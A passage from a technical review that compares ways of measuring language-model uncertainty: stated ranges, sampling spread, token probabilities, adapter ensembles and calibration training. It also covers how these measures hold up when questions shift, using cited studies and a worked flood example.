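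The percentage in the prompt may also have little effect on the intervals models give. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked for estimates as powers of ten, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the true answer 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90%, and 64% when it asked for 99%. GPT-4o-mini is an older, small model, but Qin and Andriushchenko also found that newer models widened their intervals too little when asked for a higher confidence level.

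An interval that is too narrow is easier to correct than one in the wrong place. In *CausalDS* (2026), models estimated the size of causal effects from data. Of the 95% intervals that missed the true value, 72% had roughly the right centre but were too narrow. Hobor and colleagues corrected such intervals with conformal prediction. They took 30% of the questions and divided the error in each estimate by the width of its interval. If 95% of these ratios are below 3, for example, each corrected interval extends three times its original width on either side of the estimate. After the correction, close to 95% of intervals contained the true value in most groups of questions, but the method relies on new questions being similar to those used to calculate the correction.

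All of this is a reason to test models' probability ranges before trusting them, though it doesn't prove that the ranges are too narrow. Models' verbal expressions of uncertainty may be no better than their numbers. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that these expressions mostly failed to reflect the models' underlying uncertainty.

### What varied answers can mean

The simplest measure of sampling spread is the agreement rate, the share of samples that give the most common answer. For open-ended questions, *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a measure called semantic entropy. One samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a separate language model usually judges. If group c contains a share p_c of the answers, the semantic entropy is

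H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Suppose eight of ten answers mean Paris and two mean Lyon. The entropy is 0.72 bits. It would be 0 if all ten had the same meaning and 3.32 if all ten had different meanings. Dividing the entropy by log₂ k, where k is the number of samples, gives a score between 0 and 1. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) uses this normalized score.

The version that counts answers needs only text output. The original version weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026), so it requires partial access to the model. A small sample can miss rare answers, which makes the entropy look lower than it is.

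A model's answers can have high entropy even when the model knows the relevant facts. A model that knows a coin is fair could answer "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time, which is the greatest possible spread for two answers. Answers can also vary because a question has several right answers.

Low entropy does not necessarily mean a high probability either. A model that gives a flood a 60% chance may answer "yes" every time, because "yes" is more likely to be right. Its agreement rate would then be 100%, even though it gives that answer a 40% chance of being wrong. Foster's experiments, in which most models failed to randomise when told to, suggest that models are likely to answer this way.

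### Repeating the same mistake

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time because it has learned something false. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions. Answers varied slightly more when the model was wrong, but not enough to help much in finding errors.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured agreement among answers to graduate-level science questions, using 50 samples per question from models of the GPT-4.1 family. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, but its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent and about equally accurate. The samples came from prompts written by 53 people, but when Ding repeated the comparison with a fixed prompt, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent without being more accurate.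 Part of the agreement came from the order of the options, since a preference for one position can produce the same answer repeatedly.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separates errors that a model repeats in every sample from errors that vary between samples. In larger models, the varying errors were much rarer, but the repeated ones were about as common or more common. Sampling would therefore miss a larger share of a larger model's errors.

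Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may make sampling spread a weaker signal of uncertainty. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.78 for models before this stage and 0.51, barely better than chance, for instruction-tuned ones. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to questions that the tuned models had got wrong with high confidence, the models repeated the same invented name or fact in 68.4% of cases.

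Reasoning has a similar effect on errors, according to Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Althoubi compared two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, so the weights were the same in both conditions. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If n answers are wrong and n_a of them give the particular answer a, this chance is

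Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. With four wrong answers, three of them identical, it is 6/12, or 0.5. Reasoning raised the average in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on one mathematics set and from 0.61 to 0.74 on graduate-level science questions.

Reasoning models also make fewer errors, so this doesn't make them less reliable. On average, the share of problems where fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% with reasoning. Agreement between samples can therefore still be a good sign that an answer is right, even though disagreement becomes a worse way to catch the remaining errors.

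### Probabilities from the output layer

Token probabilities do not require repeated samples. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. *Semantic Energy* (2025) uses this product to weight sampled answers. A long answer gets a low probability even if every token is likely. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, while two give 0.81. Researchers often average the tokens' log probabilities instead, which removes this direct effect of length.

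Token probabilities can also make a model look less certain than it is, because they are split between different wordings of the same answer. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "The capital is Paris" 0.2. It is 90% likely to name Paris, but no single wording is more than 40% likely. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by grouping answers with the same meaning. Multiple-choice questions avoid it too, although the order of the options and their letters can still influence the result.

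When an answer is a single token, such as a letter choosing between bets, sampling should produce each answer at a rate close to its token probability. Sampling spread and token probabilities should differ substantially only if the model writes something before the answer or the two are measured with different settings.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a question on which a Qwen model with half a billion parameters wrote D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, an entropy of 1.92 bits. If D was almost certain, five samples drawn under the same conditions should nearly always all be D. The prompt, the temperature or the text before the letter probably differed, so the example doesn't show that sampling reveals uncertainty that token probabilities miss.

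Post-training and reasoning change what these probabilities mean. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to admit ignorance can write "I don't know" with very high token probabilities, so those probabilities alone can't distinguish the refusal from a confident correct answer. In Althoubi's experiment, a higher probability for the final answer predicted that the smaller Qwen3 model was right when reasoning was off, but wrong when it was on.

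Token probabilities can contain information missing from a model's written numbers. Epstein and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer with a single whole number, the power of ten. They then read the probabilities of the different numbers and built each interval by adding numbers to it, most likely first, until their total probability passed the required level.

| Level requested | Truth inside stated interval | Truth inside interval from token probabilities |
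|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The new intervals contained the true value much more often, but at the 90% level they were so wide that they scored worse overall than the stated ones. Epstein and colleagues could test only GPT-4o-mini this way, because the interfaces of the other commercial models in the study did not return enough probabilities.

Even full access would give only one probability distribution, which doesn't distinguish a fair coin from one of unknown bias.

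### Ranges from several models

One way to get a range from token probabilities is to take the lowest and highest probability that several models assign to each answer. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, did this with five adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. They trained the adapters for the same task, but with different settings and resampled data. The credal set includes the five resulting distributions and every weighted average of them.

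The system commits to an answer only if the answer's lowest probability across adapters is higher than the highest probability of every alternative. This rule is stricter than maximality or E-admissibility. Suppose one adapter gives Paris 0.40 and Lyon 0.30, another gives Paris 0.55 and Lyon 0.45, and the others fall between them. Every adapter gives Paris a higher probability than Lyon, but the system returns both answers because Paris's lowest probability (0.40) is below Lyon's highest (0.45).

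For open-ended questions, the system adds up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning. It can't write out every possible answer, so it adds each adapter's leftover probability to the upper end of every range. An incomplete search therefore widens the ranges and makes the system more cautious.

On two multiple-choice sets, the system committed to an answer on 73% to 91% of questions, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. Manchingal and colleagues checked the ranges by grouping answers with similar confidence. In 24 of 30 groups, the share of right answers fell inside the range. This tests probability ranges against outcomes, although wide ranges pass easily.

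The ranges also adjusted to missing evidence. When Manchingal and colleagues gave the system the wrong passage for a set of reading questions, it committed to an answer on 4% to 8% of them, compared with 31% to 48% with the correct passage.

The next table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones with Gemma 2 9B, a model from 2024.

| Score | CoQA (questions about a passage) | TriviaQA (trivia, no passage) | OpenBookQA (multiple choice) |
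|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, 16 samples | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Token entropy, original model | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Token entropy, average of five adapters | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Lowest probability among five adapters | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

The comparison with semantic entropy favours the adapters because they were trained for these tasks and the original model was not. Comparing against the average of the same five adapters is fairer. Using the adapters' lowest probability instead of their average helped on the two open-ended sets but not on the multiple-choice one. This score uses only the low end of the range, not its width, so the result does not show that width alone predicts errors.

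An ensemble's range measures how much its models disagree, whereas a range from choices describes how one model bets, so the two may not match. Adding an adapter can widen the ensemble's range but never narrow it, so a range from five adapters isn't comparable with one from ten. If the original model has learned something false, all five adapters may repeat it.

Different models may share fewer errors. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) found that one model often wrote several programs with the same fault, while different models rarely shared a fault. But Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers to science questions more often than expected by chance, so agreement between models from different companies doesn't prove an answer is correct either.

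Yang and colleagues found that, in the letter puzzle, the spread between the probabilities stated by three OpenAI models identified right answers much better than the average of those probabilities did. In the question-answering test, the spread over five runs of a single model gave the best results for GPT-5 but uneven ones for Gemini. A range from repeated runs has the same weakness as one inferred from noisy choices, because extra runs can widen it even if the model's belief is exact.

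### An invented case in which the measures disagree

Suppose the model from the flood example gives these invented results. When a user asks 20 times whether the river will flood, it answers "yes" every time. When it answers without reasoning, the token probability of "yes" is 0.97. As before, it states a range of 60% to 80%, and its matching probabilities are 45% for the flood and 35% against it. Its α, measured with an unknown urn, is 0.8, so its choices imply a range of about 38% to 72%, as calculated earlier.

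Sandbags cost $5,000 and would prevent $10,000 of damage, so they are worth buying if the probability of a flood is above 50%. The sampled answers, the token probability and the stated range all support buying them. The range inferred from choices includes 50%, so it doesn't show whether they are worth buying.

Some of these results only seem to disagree. A model that assigns a flood a probability slightly above 50% could still answer "yes" every time, with a token probability close to 1. So the 20 identical answers and the 97% token probability are compatible with either range.

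The two ranges overlap, but they conflict more seriously in their midpoints, which are 70% for the stated range and 55% for the range inferred from choices. Caution can't explain this gap, because the midpoint from choices doesn't depend on α. A general preference for lotteries can't explain it either, since it would lower both matching probabilities equally and leave the midpoint unchanged. Either the wording affected the bets for and against the flood differently, or the model acts on a lower probability than it states. The results of many similar forecasts could show which range is better, but whether the river floods this spring won't be enough.

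### Comparisons on the same questions

No published study appears to compare all four measures on the same questions. Ding compared three of them on 50 science questions, using GPT-4.1-mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model assigned to its answer being true. These differences could easily be due to chance. The figure for stated confidence also covers only the 39 questions where Ding could extract a number from the reply.

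Yang and colleagues compared stated confidence, stated ranges and sampling, and Manchingal and colleagues compared sampling, token probabilities and ensembles. Neither study included bets. Kumaran and colleagues measured token probabilities, stated confidence and decisions to abstain on the same questions, but a decision to abstain doesn't reveal a range. Even in people, stated ranges were only weakly related to ranges inferred from choices. The bags of chips would be a good first test for models, because all four measures could be applied to them and the experimenter controls how much evidence the model has.

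The table compares the four measures. The number of calls listed for choices comes from the urn method described earlier, and the numbers of calls for sampling are those that Yang and colleagues and Ding used.

| Measure | What it measures | Access | Calls per question | Can it show ignorance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range from choices | Probabilities that would explain the model's bets | Text output | Up to 960, or 48 with token probabilities and no reasoning | Yes, if α is the same for urns and events and is not 1/2 |
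| Stated range | Probabilities the model writes | Text output | 1, or more if the reply fails the check | Yes, but the range may not match the model's choices |
| Sampling spread | How much the model's answers vary | Text output, plus token probabilities for some versions | 5 to 50 | Not reliably, because ambiguity also causes variation and repeated errors cause none |
| Token probability | How likely the model is to write an answer | Weights, or an interface that returns probabilities | 1 | No, because one distribution cannot separate known odds from unknown ones |

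## Which measure still tracks accuracy when the questions change?

Most of the studies so far tested a measure of confidence on one set of questions. In practice, people often check a model's confidence on some questions and then rely on it for others. For example, a hospital might test a model on exam questions and then ask it about patients. This change is called a distribution shift, and it can take several forms. The table lists what each form could break, judging by how the measures work.

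| Change | Example | What could break |
|---|---|---|
| New subject | From trivia to law | A rescaling of stated confidence fitted on trivia, or a range from choices if the model's ambiguity attitude differs between subjects |
| New answer format | From multiple choice to free text | Token probabilities, because different wordings now share the probability of one answer |
| Harder questions | From school to university mathematics | The calibration of any measure that falls more slowly than accuracy |
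| Events after training | From past floods to next year's | Sampling spread and token probabilities, if the model always names the likelier outcome |
| Misleading context | A false report in the prompt | All four measures, if the model believes the report |

A change in the questions can make a measure badly calibrated without affecting its discrimination, meaning how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a measure gives a high score to 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and a low score to the rest, so its AUROC is 0.75. On questions that the model gets right 80% of the time, 91% of the high-scoring answers and 53% of the low-scoring ones are right, and a researcher rescales the scores to those percentages. On harder questions, which the model gets right only 40% of the time, 64% of the high-scoring answers and 16% of the low-scoring ones are right. The AUROC is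 still 0.75, but the calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.32.

Differences in accuracy also complicate comparisons between models, which is why *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) controls for accuracy when comparing their calibration.

### Training a model to state better confidence

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether training in one set of subjects improves a model's confidence in others. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on academic questions (MMLU-Pro), school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia (TriviaQA). They then tested both models on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench).

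For each training question, the researchers sampled ten answers from the model and counted how often the most common one appeared. They then looked up how accurate the model was on questions with that level of agreement. Eight matching answers out of ten might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%. They trained the model to state this percentage, after adding or subtracting up to five points of random noise. The training therefore taught the model to express in a single reply how much its sampled answers would vary, corrected for overconfidence.

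In a separate kind of training, the model saw two questions and learned to pick the one on which its sampled answers agreed more. Another copy of the model received both kinds of training. The table shows how well GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence tracked accuracy in the new subjects after training.

| Training | AUROC: TruthfulQA | MetaMedQA | LegalBench | Calibration error: TruthfulQA | MetaMedQA | LegalBench |
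|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Stating confidence | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Comparing questions | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Training on both tasks gave the best discrimination in every new subject. Across all three subjects, it gave an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.73 for training on stated confidence alone. The gain was small but statistically significant. Training on comparisons alone did not raise AUROC in any of them. Accuracy stayed about the same, so better answers can't explain the improvement.

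Calibration transferred less well. After training on stated confidence, the calibration error was at most 0.08 on new questions from the training subjects, but 0.18 to 0.20 in the other subjects. On TruthfulQA, calibration was worse than before training, although the AUROC had improved. The paper does not mark the worse calibration as statistically significant. Training taught the model to lower its confidence, which may have gone too far on TruthfulQA, where its calibration was already fairly good. The model had been badly overconfident on the training questions, partly because the researchers had removed many of those it answered the same way every time.

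The next table shows how often the same models picked the question they got right, counting only pairs with exactly one right answer.

| Training | TruthfulQA | MetaMedQA | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Stating confidence | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Comparing questions | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that stating confidence and comparing confidence are separate skills that a model learns separately. The evidence mostly supports this, but training on stated confidence alone significantly improved confidence comparisons between medical questions. None of the changes on LegalBench was statistically significant.

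Results for stated confidence were similar in Llama 3.1 70B, where adding comparison training raised average AUROC in the new subjects from 0.70 to 0.74. Adding training on stated confidence improved GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons but not Llama's. Models trained to compare questions from only one subject improved little or not at all in the others.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports more transfer between tasks. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether to answer a question or delegate it, and the model's stated confidence improved even though the training contained no confidence scores. They measured this improvement by how closely stated confidence matched the model's uncertainty between the answer options, not by how often the answers were right. Learning from choices may therefore have made the two measures agree better without making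 either more accurate.

### Rewarding calibration

Training by reinforcement learning usually rewards a model only for right answers, which gives it no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier score for the model's stated confidence q. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

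p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

which is highest when q equals p. At that point the reward is p², so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. It can't benefit from giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating zero confidence, because that earns nothing.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack the information it needed. Then they tested it on six other question sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. For comparison, they trained another copy with rewards only for right answers ("ordinary training" in the table) and measured its confidence in several ways. One way used a separate classifier, a second language model trained to predict whether that copy's answers were right.

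| Measure | AUROC: HotpotQA | AUROC: new sets | Calibration error: HotpotQA | Calibration error: new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Token probability, ordinary training | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Stated confidence, calibration reward | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Token probability best separated right answers from wrong ones on HotpotQA, but it lost more than half of its advantage over chance on the new question sets. Stated confidence with the calibration reward kept nearly all of its ability to separate them. Its calibration worsened much more, though it was still the best calibrated of the four.

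The token probabilities were too high on both kinds of question. Damani and colleagues attribute this to the model settling on an answer while it reasons. Nobody rescaled these probabilities, and doing so would probably improve their calibration. They also come from a model trained without the calibration reward, so the table compares training methods as well as confidence measures.

The reward did not make the model's confidence fully coherent on new questions either. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidence in them added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but more than 1 on unfamiliar question sets.

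Training on mathematics instead of HotpotQA transferred less well to new subjects, where the AUROC was 0.60 for stated confidence with the calibration reward and 0.52 for token probability. A version that first learned from 500 examples of how to analyse uncertainty reached 0.66, but its accuracy on the new subjects was only 44%, compared with 53% for ordinary training, which is too large a drop to justify the better confidence scores.

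### Three scores from the same model

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared several scores from a single trained model, so differences in training could not affect the comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with Damani and colleagues' reward, then tested it on eight sets of mathematics questions and eight sets of trivia, reading and general reasoning questions.

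| Score | AUROC: mathematics | AUROC: other subjects | Calibration error: mathematics | Calibration error: other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Average over the token probabilities of its first decimal digit | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Average stated confidence among samples with the most common answer | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

Changing the subject of the questions lowered every score's AUROC by 0.13 to 0.15, while the scores differed from each other by at most 0.03. Their calibration errors on the new subjects were also almost the same. All of them use the model's stated confidence, so it isn't surprising that they got worse by similar amounts. The table doesn't include results for the token probability of the answer itself or for plain agreement between sampled answers.

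Wang and colleagues think part of the problem is that models learn to state only a few high confidence values. If a model almost never states 40%, reinforcement learning has few chances to reward it for doing so when 40% is right. So before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples with confidence values spread over the whole scale. This improved all three scores in both kinds of subject. In the new subjects, the calibration error fell to 0.18 or 0.19, and the AUROC rose to between 0.71 and 0.73.

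Without the reinforcement learning, this extra stage nearly halved the original model's calibration error in the new subjects, from 0.47 to 0.25. But it also lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, which means the scores became worse at finding errors, a decline that a researcher who looked only at calibration would have missed.

Wang and colleagues also looked for a confidence cutoff above which they could be 95% sure that no more than 20% of the answers were wrong. In mathematics, the model with the calibration reward could answer 86% of questions. In the other subjects it could answer none, because no cutoff met the requirement even when the researchers used half of the new questions to look for one. With the extra training, it could answer 20% of the questions in those subjects, while a perfect ranking of the same kind of answers would have allowed about 55%. Fitting a cutoff to the new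 questions can't make up for scores that separate right answers from wrong ones poorly.

### Harder questions and different prompts

Questions can become harder even when the subject stays the same. For the model with the calibration reward, accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, than on the easier MATH-500, but average confidence was only about 10 points lower. The model was slightly underconfident on the easier set and overconfident by 23 points on the harder one, so raising or lowering all its confidence scores by the same amount would have improved calibration on one set and worsened it on the other.

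A different prompt can change token probabilities as much as a different subject can. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the answer's token probability in different contexts, including the question alone and the original prompt, which had asked the model for its best guess and the probability that it was right.

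| Measure | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Token probability after the question alone | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.76 | 0.31 |

On average, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability in one context and worse in the other. The better measure changed in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and 8 of those changes are unlikely to be due to chance. The calibration errors were identical even though the average token probability was 0.15 after the question alone, which was usually too low, and 0.73 after the original prompt, which was always too high.

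Most of the change came from the instructions. Asking for a short answer, without mentioning confidence, brought token probability level with stated confidence. The AUROC of token probability changed by 0.19 between Kim and Kang's contexts, more than the 0.12 it lost in Damani and colleagues' test on new subjects. So a study that changes both the questions and the prompt can't show which change made a measure fail.

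### Events after training

Forecasts are a special case because the answer doesn't exist yet when the model gives its confidence. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared stated probabilities with sampling on questions about real events. For sampling, the researchers asked each model for a yes or no ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as the model's forecast.

Sampling gave clearly less accurate forecasts than stated probabilities and did not consistently improve calibration. Weighting each yes or no by the model's confidence in it helped calibration, but the forecasts were still less accurate. This may be because models tend to give the more likely answer every time.

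For forecasts, asking for a probability seems better than counting yes-or-no answers, though GPT-5 ranked first with every method. The comparison covered only forecasting questions, so it doesn't show how much worse either method works when the questions change from known facts to future events. It also didn't include bets.

### Misleading context

Adding misleading information to a prompt can make a model wrong about things it knows. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on questions that each had answered correctly without any context. Adding a false but relevant statement made the models switch to the wrong answer it suggested in 75% of cases. True statements that did not apply to the question, such as a fact about a different river, misled the models in 29% of cases. OLMo-2-13B accounted for much of this, at 73%, while the other five models ranged from 16% to 26%.

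Confidence scores may not reveal these errors. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025), misleading passages also turned right answers into wrong ones, which models often gave with high certainty. Qwen2.5-7B was more certain of these wrong answers than of the right answers it gave without the passage. A score based on that certainty would rank some of the new errors above answers the model got right on its own.

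Bets would probably not solve this problem, because a model that believes a false report about the river will bet on it, and its choices could imply a narrow range around the wrong probability. The range would widen only if the model allowed that the report might be false.

### Checking a range against what happens

No published study appears to have tested how well ranges from choices track accuracy under any of these shifts, so it is unknown whether they do better or worse than the other measures. Smolin and Wilder tested across subjects but did not measure accuracy.

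Testing them requires a way to compare a range with outcomes, and one flood isn't enough to show whether a range was right. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, instead compares ranges with the number of events that happen in a group:

sum of the lower probabilities ≤ number of events ≤ sum of the upper probabilities

If a model gives the range 0.38 to 0.72 for each of 100 towns, between 38 and 72 of them should flood. A count slightly outside this range could be due to chance. Even if the floods were independent and each had a probability of 0.38, fewer than 30 towns would flood about 4% of the time. One storm can flood many towns at once, so larger deviations are possible too.

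A range that passes this test also limits what a policy could gain or lose. In the earlier example, sandbags cost $5,000 and prevent $10,000 of damage. Buying them for all 100 towns would gain $5,000 in each town that floods and lose $5,000 in each that doesn't. If 38 to 72 towns flood, the total would be between a loss of $120,000 and a gain of $220,000.

However, Höltgen points out that a forecast of 0 to 1 always passes. Of the 100 towns, between 0 and 100 will flood whatever happens, so a model could pass without knowing anything about rivers. Under that forecast, the sandbags could lose or gain up to $500,000, which doesn't help anyone decide. Researchers therefore also have to consider the forecast's width. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) evaluates credal sets by their coverage and efficiency, so a set should contain the right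 distribution without being larger than necessary.

Errors in different groups can also cancel out. Suppose a model gives each of 50 valley towns a probability of flooding between 0.8 and 0.9, and each of 50 hill towns a probability between 0.1 and 0.2. If 30 valley towns and 20 hill towns flood, the total of 50 lies between the summed limits of 45 and 55. But 60% of the valley towns and 40% of the hill towns flooded, both far outside their ranges. The test should therefore be run separately for each subject and each level of probability.

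A stricter statistical test checks whether the credal set contains a well-calibrated forecast. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) lets the position of that forecast within the set vary from case to case. This is useful if the low end is right for some questions and the high end for others, but a very wide set can still pass easily. Singh and colleagues note that calibration and proper scoring, which go together for exact probabilities, can conflict for ranges, so a range that passes a calibration test may still score poorly.

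### Does a wide range predict errors?

If width reflects ignorance, forecasts with wide ranges should be further from the truth. One check is whether the squared error between the midpoint and the outcome is larger for wide ranges, but this check can fail even when the widths are informative.

Take a group of events whose ranges all have a midpoint of 0.7. If every event has a true probability of 0.7, the average squared error is

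0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Now suppose half of the events have a probability of 0.5 and the other half 0.9. The midpoint is wrong for every event, but 70% of them still happen, so the average squared error is again 0.21.

The difference appears when the researcher separates events with narrow ranges from events with wide ones. Events with narrow ranges around 0.7 should happen about 70% of the time in every subject, whereas those with wide ranges around 0.7 could happen 50% of the time in one subject and 90% in another. Comparing subjects is therefore a good way to test whether the widths are informative. If they are, frequencies should vary more between subjects for wide ranges than for narrow ones with the same midpoint. The midpoints should match because ranges near 0 or 1 have less room to be wide, and events with such ranges are also easier to predict.

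Researchers can also rank answers by the width of their ranges, drop the widest first, and plot the accuracy of the rest. This shows whether width helps avoid errors, but not whether the ranges are correct. Suppose a model answers 300 questions, and its ranges for the probability of being right fall into three groups.

| Range | Answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 100 | 70 |
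| 0.45 to 0.55 | 100 | 50 |

Every group passes the frequency test, and overall accuracy is 70%. Dropping the 100 answers with the widest ranges leaves accuracy at 70% (140 of 200), while dropping the 100 with the lowest midpoints raises it to 80% (160 of 200). The curve for width is flat even though nothing is wrong with the ranges, so researchers should also plot accuracy against the midpoint and lower end of each range. Width may be more useful for deciding which questions deserve more research, because the model knows least about the questions with the widest ranges.

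### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would apply all the measures to the same answers in familiar and unfamiliar subjects, without changing the prompt. It could then change one thing at a time, as *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) does. The paper puts three earlier questions and answers, from either the same subject or a different one, before each new question. In other tests, it adds typos or tells the model to be confident. None of these changes affects the right answer, so a good measure should still separate right answers from wrong ones.

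Scores from comparing answers depend on what else is in the pool, so the familiar and unfamiliar questions would need the same anchors. For ranges inferred from choices, the experimenter should measure the model's ambiguity attitude again in each subject, using bets with known ranges. Otherwise, the experimenter could mistake a change in caution for a change in knowledge.

The number of calls required may explain why nobody has done this. Each range takes up to 960 calls, so a test with 100 questions in each of two subjects could take 192,000. The shortcut that relies on the alpha rule needs about 400 calls per question if the experimenter measures α only once per subject, which takes 200 calls. This would reduce the total to about 80,000. However, if the alpha rule failed in the new subject, the failure would look like a change in the model's uncertainty.
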